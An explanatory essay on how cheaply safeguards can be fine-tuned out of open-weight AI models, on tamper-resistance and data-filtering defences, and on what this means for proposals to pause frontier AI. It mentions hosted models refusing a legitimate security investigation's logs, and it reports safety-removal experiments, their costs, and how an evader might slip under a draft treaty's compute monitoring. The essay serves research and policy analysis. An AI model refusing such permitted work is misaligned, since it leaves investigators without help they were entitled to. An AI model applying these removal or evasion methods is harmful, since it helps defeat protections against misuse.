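# What the removal of safeguards from open-weight models shows about pausing frontier AI

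## What would a pause stop, and how might released models defeat it?

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust these numbers over weeks or months, until the model can hold a conversation or write software. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Companies such as Anthropic keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

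Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown in experiments that people who download an open-weight model can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, in some cases for a few dollars. Some researchers and legislators have called for a pause, which would be a binding halt to frontier runs (training runs large enough to produce a model at or beyond the current best), by one country or by agreement among several. The experiments raise the worry that a pause might achieve very little if dangerous models are already public, or soon could be.

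### Willingness and capability

After its first large training run, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They do much of this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and this can make it comply with harmful requests again.

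A company that hosts its own model can also filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. These defences are separate from the weights, so a downloaded copy doesn't have them. This is why one explainer for policy readers is titled *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*.

Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog, passes on the case of a security team that was investigating an attack by AI agents and had logs full of real attack commands. The team first sent the logs to commercially hosted frontier models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to work out what had happened.

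Willingness here means only whether a model answers a request or refuses it, and capability means whether the answer is any good. The hosted models were presumably capable of the team's task, but they refused it. GLM-5.2 was both willing and capable for this task. A much weaker model that refused nothing would have accepted the same logs but produced useless output.

A dangerous capability is the ability to give real help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. An attacker who removes a model's safety training likewise adds no knowledge of subjects such as biology. The removal makes the model comply with harmful requests, which may expose a dangerous capability that refusals had hidden from testers.

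### The argument against a pause, step by step

The case against a pause runs like this:

1. Nobody can recall released weights.
2. Anyone can remove their safeguards cheaply.
3. The model underneath is dangerous, or someone can cheaply make it so.
4. Halting new frontier runs therefore leaves the danger in place.

This chain is reconstructed from separately published claims and is not any one author's case against a pause. Its most secure claim is the first, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026) starts from this claim in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and also describes a case where the developer still had control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not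 check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, which no developer could do to copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

The experiments on cheap removal support the second claim but don't establish the third. Counting refusals before and after fine-tuning shows how often the model answers. To learn whether the answers would help anyone do harm, somebody has to test them, ideally against what a person could do with a search engine and a textbook. A model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely and still be useless to a bioterrorist, so cheap removal doesn't show whether released models are dangerous.

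Cheap removal still matters. If a developer publishes a model that can help design a pathogen, and relies on safety training to keep that help from the public, cheap removal means the developer has in effect given it to everyone. The risk depends on both what the model can do and how much it costs to remove the safeguards. The second half of step 3, that someone can cheaply *make* the model dangerous, also needs its own evidence, because adding an ability a model lacks is a different task from removing a refusal.

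The argument has a smaller gap just before its conclusion. Even if some released models are dangerous now, a pause could keep the danger from growing. The first three steps support the claim that a pause would not undo the harm already possible. They support the much stronger claim that a pause would achieve little only if released models can keep getting more dangerous without new frontier training runs.

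### Preventing superintelligence and preventing misuse

How much the removal of safeguards matters depends on what a pause is for. One aim is to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which might escape human control. The other is to prevent misuse, where a person uses an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon.

The argument is strong against the second aim, preventing misuse. Misuse takes one malicious person and one sufficiently capable model, and if that model is already public, a ban on training its successors won't keep it from that person. The argument is much weaker against the first aim, preventing superintelligence, because superintelligence does not exist yet and removing refusals from a lesser model does not create it. Released weights would defeat a ban on superintelligence only if someone could build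 on them to make something far more capable without a training run large enough for the authorities to notice, or could use them to speed up the research that leads there.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also treats human misuse as more troubling than takeover by an open-weight model, partly because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed models are well behaved, that lead gives time to warn of a dangerous open model and prepare for it. But a pause that bound only the leading companies would let others close the lead this argument depends on.

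Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe from any superintelligence built with present methods, make much the same point about countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore insist that a halt must extend to every country. They want one mainly because they fear AI takeover, though a halt would also reduce other risks, including misuse.

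### A pause in detail: the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI proposal, published in November 2025, is a treaty text in fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would do the monitoring. The central limits apply to the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps). A separate, lower limit applies to post-training, which is all training after a model's first large run, including fine-tuning. The table below shows the thresholds from MIRI's *Summary*. The last column is a rough estimate of how long each amount of training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming that each performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and averages half that.

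| Amount of training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to two weeks |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | More than two weeks |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than five months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than four years |

The draft would require states to move any cluster larger than sixteen H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen of the chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report the code, the data and the expected FLOP, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could examine the model at set points and halt the run if the findings were alarming. It could also authorise specialised runs, such as those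 for medical purposes.

The ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, so the agreement would prohibit training either from scratch. They chose a cautious ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

But both of those models are already public, and the draft leaves people free to use them. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, and MIRI set the thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. These limits would not cover the removal of safeguards either. One H100 running for an hour, which costs a few dollars to rent, performs about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than one five-thousandth of the monitoring threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover a job that small would mean inspecting almost everyone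 who owns a good graphics card.

The draft restricts large modifications more effectively. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 and trains it further is doing post-training, so the cap of 10^23 FLOP applies, which is about one fortieth of the computation originally used to train the model. Whether that is enough to make a harmless model dangerous is an empirical question, and the answer may change as training methods improve.

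As the table's last column shows, the owner of 16 H100s could pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks and the post-training cap in about five months. (Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve those times.) Such a run would break the agreement, but inspectors don't visit clusters this small, so detection would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A bigger run is harder to hide, since a 10^24 FLOP run would occupy the same cluster for about four years. An evader would do better to link many small clusters, so the draft restricts research into distributed training. It also restricts research into methods that would sharply cut the computation needed to develop superintelligence.

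How well the agreement works depends on when it starts. Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They expect that a training run of 10^24 FLOP will later produce a more capable model than it would today, perhaps a much more capable one, though the technical body could lower the thresholds in response. They also want the halt to come before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. The agreement can stop developers from training and releasing a dangerous model, but its limits on new training come too late for one that has already been released.

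### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The proposal now before the US Congress that comes closest to a pause is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it on September 3, 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, which means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin immediately and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to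 pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill's threshold for the pause is ten times MIRI's ceiling. If size were the only test, an American company could keep training and releasing models as large as gpt-oss-120B throughout the pause.

However, the bill's second test concerns what a system can do. It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Another is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. It points out that the sponsors themselves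 describe today's models as able to automate research.

The word "possess" would, on its face, make the ban cover anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of a released model with one of the listed traits, whatever the size of the training run that produced it. Neither Roll Call nor the sponsors' short summary mentions released weights, so how far the ban would reach in practice is unclear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, predates the bill's introduction and defines superintelligence to include any system that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities. That definition could cover a released model that needed only one inexpensive round of fine-tuning to reach that level. Press accounts of the introduced text describe a narrower definition, based on exceeding human performance.

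Even on the broadest reading, the bill would face the problem of recalling copies already released. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and prosecutors could seek up to 20 years in prison for some violations. They could use those powers against a company, or against an American who kept a prohibited model file. For copies in other countries, the bill relies on diplomacy, instructing the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements.

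## How cheaply can safety training be removed from released weights?

Removing a model's refusals is cheap partly because fine-tuning can leave almost all of the model's weights unchanged. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large grids of weights. Each matrix W multiplies a list of numbers x to produce another list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in W. For a large model, this takes many GPUs (the chips used for training), because they must hold all the weights in memory, along with other numbers that record how to change each one.

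Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps W fixed and trains a small add-on beside it. The add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes

Wx + BAx.

Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 10,000, they hold 200,000 numbers in total, or 0.2% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until training changes B. BA can change the output in only a few independent ways (ten in this example), but that is enough to stop a model refusing. The finished add-on is a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the model. LoRA is a standard tool with many harmless uses.

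### The 2023 experiments

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, applied LoRA to a model that Meta had released with extensive safety training. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. Software counted the refusals, and a person then read all the altered model's answers to add any the software had missed. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, barely changed, going from 0.62 to 0.63. The researchers did not publish the altered weights, the training examples or the exact method.

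Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can remove a model's safety training. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Harmfulness rate before | After |
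|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also eroded the safety training, though much less. A business that customises a model for a harmless purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its earlier safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse.

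Fine-tuning can also remove safety training from closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own servers but fine-tuned versions of it on examples that customers uploaded. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not flag the harmful examples used to remove the safety training.

But OpenAI could still act on these results, which Qi and colleagues shared with the company before publishing them. The owner of a closed model can screen uploads more strictly, add its own safety examples to every customer's training, or withdraw the fine-tuning service, whereas nobody can make a person with a downloaded copy of Llama add safety examples. In one test, mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

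### The fall in cost

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also worked with Pranav Gade on the first BadLlama experiment (2023), which removed the safety training from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat in tens of hours. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) continued the series at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-weight version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Volkov estimates that the original training of an earlier 65-billion-weight Llama would have taken a single GPU more than 100 years.

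The $200 and $2.50 figures cover different things, so they don't show that the cost fell eighty-fold in about nine months. The $200 was an upper limit that included the cost of making the training examples. Volkov reused examples from the earlier experiments, so the $2.50 paid only for computing time.

Volkov also estimates that removing safety training from a model about as good at MMLU as Llama 3 8B took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is a rough one, scaled up from a fine-tuning job published in 2023. Part of the fall also comes from models getting smaller. Llama 3 8B scored about as well on MMLU as the earlier Llama with 65 billion weights, and a smaller model takes less compute to fine-tune. So the methods probably improved less than the trend suggests.

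The exact rate hardly matters for the argument about a pause. A cost of $2.50 was already too low to deter anyone, and most users didn't have to pay even that. Volkov notes that somebody published a version of Llama 3 70B without its safeguards 20 days after Meta released the original.

### Why so little training is enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, and call this shallow safety alignment.

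Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when researchers made it begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that instructions for a crime rarely follow an apology. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its answers with a refusal.

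They also compared the two versions token by token. At each position in a harmful answer, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token t. If the safety-trained version gives it probability p(t) and the original gives it q(t), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)],

which is zero where the two agree completely. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. The way developers train models may explain this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets as far as the middle of a harmful answer, so the training has little effect on what it would write there.

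Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens of the model's answers most. Six updates to the weights raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. If refusing depends mainly on how an answer begins, a few updates can undo it without much effect on the model's knowledge, which would explain why exam scores barely change.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research that found that refusals in Llama models depend on about 50 attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. It also cites evidence that post-training shifts how a model represents refusal but preserves its representations of knowledge. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in their first, much larger training run. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),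 a survey, warns that the evidence comes from selected models and settings. That evidence doesn't establish that safety training always leaves a model's core reasoning unchanged.

### Newer models

Newer tests give little sign that developers have solved the problem, even though they have had time to improve their safety training since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. They did the same to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request. Afterwards, each scored over 80% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a test that grades how specific and convincing the answers are as well as whether the model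 refuses. The researchers thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the three closed models against their method.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared tampering methods more broadly, testing nine kinds, with many variations of each, on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model, including five with defences against tampering, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 after at least one kind of tampering. Most of the 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

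Fine-tuning on harmless data can also still make models more harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning substantially raised the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on the same scale.

Open models differ in how easily their refusals can be removed, and size is a poor guide to which ones resist. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) graded 24 open models on this. It put Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, in the most susceptible class and the far smaller Qwen3-14B in the resistant one.

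Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight successor to Kimi K2, on July 27, 2026. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from that month by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, nobody outside the company yet knew whether K3's safeguards could be removed in the same way. British and American government testers had already found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop software exploits. Kimi K3 is too large to run on home hardware, but Hadley points out that a hosting company in a permissive country could run an altered copy and sell access to it.

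### What a refusal rate measures

For most requests, the test used in *Badllama 3* counts an attempt to answer as a success, so a model could score highly while producing gibberish, as Volkov points out. An attempt to write malware counts even if the code doesn't run, whereas a request for copyrighted text counts only if the model reproduces the text correctly. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B's success rate rose from 39% to 100% on cybercrime requests but went from 33% to 32% on copyright requests. Other methods of getting round safeguards also do badly on copyright, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it shows how much a model's score can depend on whether the test requires a correct answer or just an attempt.

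In tests by Murphy and colleagues, one altered version of the DeepSeek model refused only 1.7% of requests and had a harmfulness score above 93%, higher than that of the version they chose to report. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. Hossain and colleagues set their limit on lost exam marks because, without it, some models looked very harmful but had lost much of their ability.

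General exams detect this kind of damage, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of their day had limited potential for misuse, and worried more about future ones.

Refusal counts can also make a model look safer than it is. Hadley's article reports a pilot test of 27 models, in which 57% of responses to terrorism-related requests were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Software that looks for refusal phrases could easily count those answers as refusals. Two of the 27 were altered models that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But the overall results show that many models answer harmful requests even with their safeguards in place, so removing the safeguards may increase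 harmful answers by less than a drop in refusals from 95% to under 1% suggests.

Lermen and colleagues urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before they release a model's weights. Murphy and colleagues recommended assuming that any model outsiders can fine-tune is as dangerous as its most dangerous version. Neither group discussed a pause, and their advice would apply with or without one. A developer can largely prevent misuse through fine-tuning by keeping a dangerous model's weights private and not letting customers fine-tune it.

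### Altered models in circulation

Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can usually download one that somebody else has altered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched uploads to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

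Other counts differ. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 from a simple keyword search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. All these totals are approximate. 10a Labs sorted its search results with a language model, without human checks, and several of its entries may contain the same weights. Download figures don't show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

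The growth in altered models is clearer than their total number. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before November 2025, when an automated tool made removing safety training much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards. The share of new uploads built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and most of these were built on Alibaba's Qwen family. But about 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than the largest open-weight models. Altered models also don't always comply with unsafe requests. In an earlier survey that 10a Labs cites, 8,608 altered models answered 74.1% of them.

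10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking and fraud, and the rest as ambiguous.

Taking models down has had a limited effect. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so removing a few large accounts would do more than pursuing the thousand or so people who make the originals. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies are still circulating.

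## Can safeguards be made to survive fine-tuning?

The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to a downloaded copy of a model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers call this a tamper-resistant safeguard, and they have tried to make one in two ways. Some train a finished model further so that later attempts to alter it fail. Others keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model can provide little dangerous information even if it stops refusing.

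### Training a finished model to resist alteration

Tamirisa and co-authors introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in 2024. It adjusts a model's weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the procedure as a loop. The training program simulates a short harmful fine-tuning job on the current weights, θ. It measures how far the altered version prefers harmful answers to refusals, then changes the original weights in the direction that would have left the altered version safer. The loop repeats hundreds of times. In symbols, training tries to minimise

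E[H(attack(θ))] + λK(θ).

H is the model's harmfulness after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. K is a penalty that grows when the model gets worse at harmless text or when its internal activity drifts from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without K, training could make the model resistant by ruining its general abilities.

A later method called SEAM aims to train a model so that the changes that would improve its harmful answers also damage its general performance. An attacker who kept fine-tuning it would then end up with a broken model.

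TAR prepares a model only for the attacks its designers simulate. These simulations have to be short because every pass through the training loop includes a fine-tuning job. When Kuo and colleagues trained TAR models, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. A real attacker can run many more steps and can choose a method after studying the defence.

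Qi and co-authors examined TAR in a paper for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found that claims about its durability depended on how the tests were run. Minor adjustments to the fine-tuning could defeat the safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues cite Qi's paper and another as evidence that TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparisons, calling it resource-intensive and delicate.

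This gap between designers' and outsiders' results is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers tested them, the best defences lasted several hundred steps. Designers had also used different attacks and measures of harm, so their results were hard to compare.

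TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, applied the same test to the defences. Five defended models failed it, all of them versions of one Llama model, and one of them used TAR. The team used the weights that each defence's designers had released, so a careless copy of the method can't explain the failures. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful result in which the model's loss of ability stayed within their limit. This standard is harsh but realistic, because an attacker can also keep trying and needs only one success.

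In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found that even simpler methods, which involve no fine-tuning, could get past both TAR and SEAM. They argue that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered text for one model and, for the others, versions filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

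The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, and cleared the roughly nine in ten that contained few or none. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged whether the remaining documents were about the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The team also tested a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total.

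The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on it. They also substantially resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

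A few examples can undo a refusal, but they can't teach virology to a model that has barely read any.

The models were small, though, and the team stopped training once they could reach about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. A much larger model might work out some of the removed material from harmless text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering. They also note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher might notice that loss even if it didn't affect scores on a general exam.

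The filtered models had a more immediate weakness. They lacked the dangerous knowledge themselves, but could still use it when somebody supplied it in a document or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

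This matters more for current models, many of which routinely search the web and read papers. An attacker using a filtered model still needs the information to be available somewhere, and somebody has to find it and tell good sources from bad. A trained biologist could do that far more easily than the novice whom developers worry about most, so filtering probably protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

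Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection. Removing a narrow topic does not seem to, and neither does filtering aimed at a general tendency such as toxicity. They leave the question open for hacking, because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a defender.

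### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI tried removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier that it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the company considers the model its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-weight class. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing the material before releasing the weights lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

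The filtering roughly doubled K3.1 Pro's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57.5 points higher than Kimi K3, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is therefore still far better at hacking than the model Moonshot released in July.

Moonshot's results don't show that the *Deep Ignorance* approach fails at large scale, because Moonshot probably did something different. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with the main differences in post-training. If so, Moonshot removed hacking material only from the later stages, after the base model had already learned from whatever was in Kimi K3's training data.

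There are also reasons to expect filtering to work less well for hacking than for biology. Software exploits are programs, and finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug, so a model good at reading unfamiliar code already has much of the necessary skill. It can also run an attempt, read the error message and try again within seconds, which lets it discover things that nobody taught it. Much of biology, by contrast, consists of experimental results that a model could not work out by reasoning, and testing a guess in a laboratory may take several days. This argument rests on the nature of the two subjects, not on a measured comparison.

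Kimi K3 offers some evidence that general skill does not make up for missing training material, though this depends on an allegation about how K3 was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was weak at exploits despite strong general scores. The article gives a possible explanation, based on an American official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so those outputs would have contained few examples of it.

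But K3.1 Pro then reached 81% with hacking material filtered out of its training data. Maier reports that Moonshot had given the model substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Either this general training closed most of the gap or the filter missed a great deal, and Moonshot's scores are not enough to tell which.

They also don't show how durable the reduction is. The weights have been public only since November 4, and outside researchers don't seem to have published results on whether fine-tuning restores the lost points. Many attackers would have little reason to fine-tune the model, since it still passes four-fifths of the test. Durability will matter more if other developers rely on the same method. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*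 (2026).

### Durability as a cost to the attacker

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

Safes are rated in a similar way. A common American rating means that professional testers with tools failed to get in within 30 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether 30 minutes is enough. A model's safeguard could be rated by how much more money, data, skill and time an attacker needs when it is in place. A developer could then say that a safeguard multiplies the resources an attacker needs by ten, or by a thousand.

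The defences in TamperBench do badly by this measure. Removing the refusals of Llama 3 8B cost less than 50 cents in 2024. If a defence forced an attacker to repeat TamperBench's whole search, with 40 trials for each of nine kinds of tampering, the attacker would need 360 trials. At 50 cents each, they would cost $180, which is still cheap.

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did better, but computing costs would not deter many people there either. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about

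6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would take one H100, running at half its full speed, about seven hours and cost perhaps $20 in rental. For a model with a hundred times as many active weights, it might cost $2,000. The smaller job would use about one eight-hundredth of the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require monitoring. Collecting the text would be harder, since 300 million tokens is the length of more than 2,000 books and the attacker would need to know which material was relevant.

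But $20 is the computing cost of an attack that the filtered models largely withstood, so fully restoring the knowledge would cost more, by an unknown amount. To measure that cost, testers would have to continue the attack until the safeguard failed. They would also need to try cheaper methods, such as giving the model documents that contain the knowledge, because an attacker will choose the easiest one.

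Even an accurate estimate of what it costs to remove a safeguard can mislead, because only one person has to pay. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single altered model can spread to many users. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop nearly everyone from removing it themselves, but would give little protection once somebody had uploaded an altered model. The largest models are a partial exception. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

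The protection also depends on whether another developer has published an equally capable model without the safeguard, because an attacker can download that one instead.

### The decision not to release

A developer who doubts that a safeguard will last can keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, want developers to set more cautious risk limits for open releases than for models that stay on a company's servers, because a release can't be undone.

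On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek set out rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page policy summary that repeats the company's commitment to open weights. Under the policy, publishing weights now requires approval separate from permission to offer the model online.

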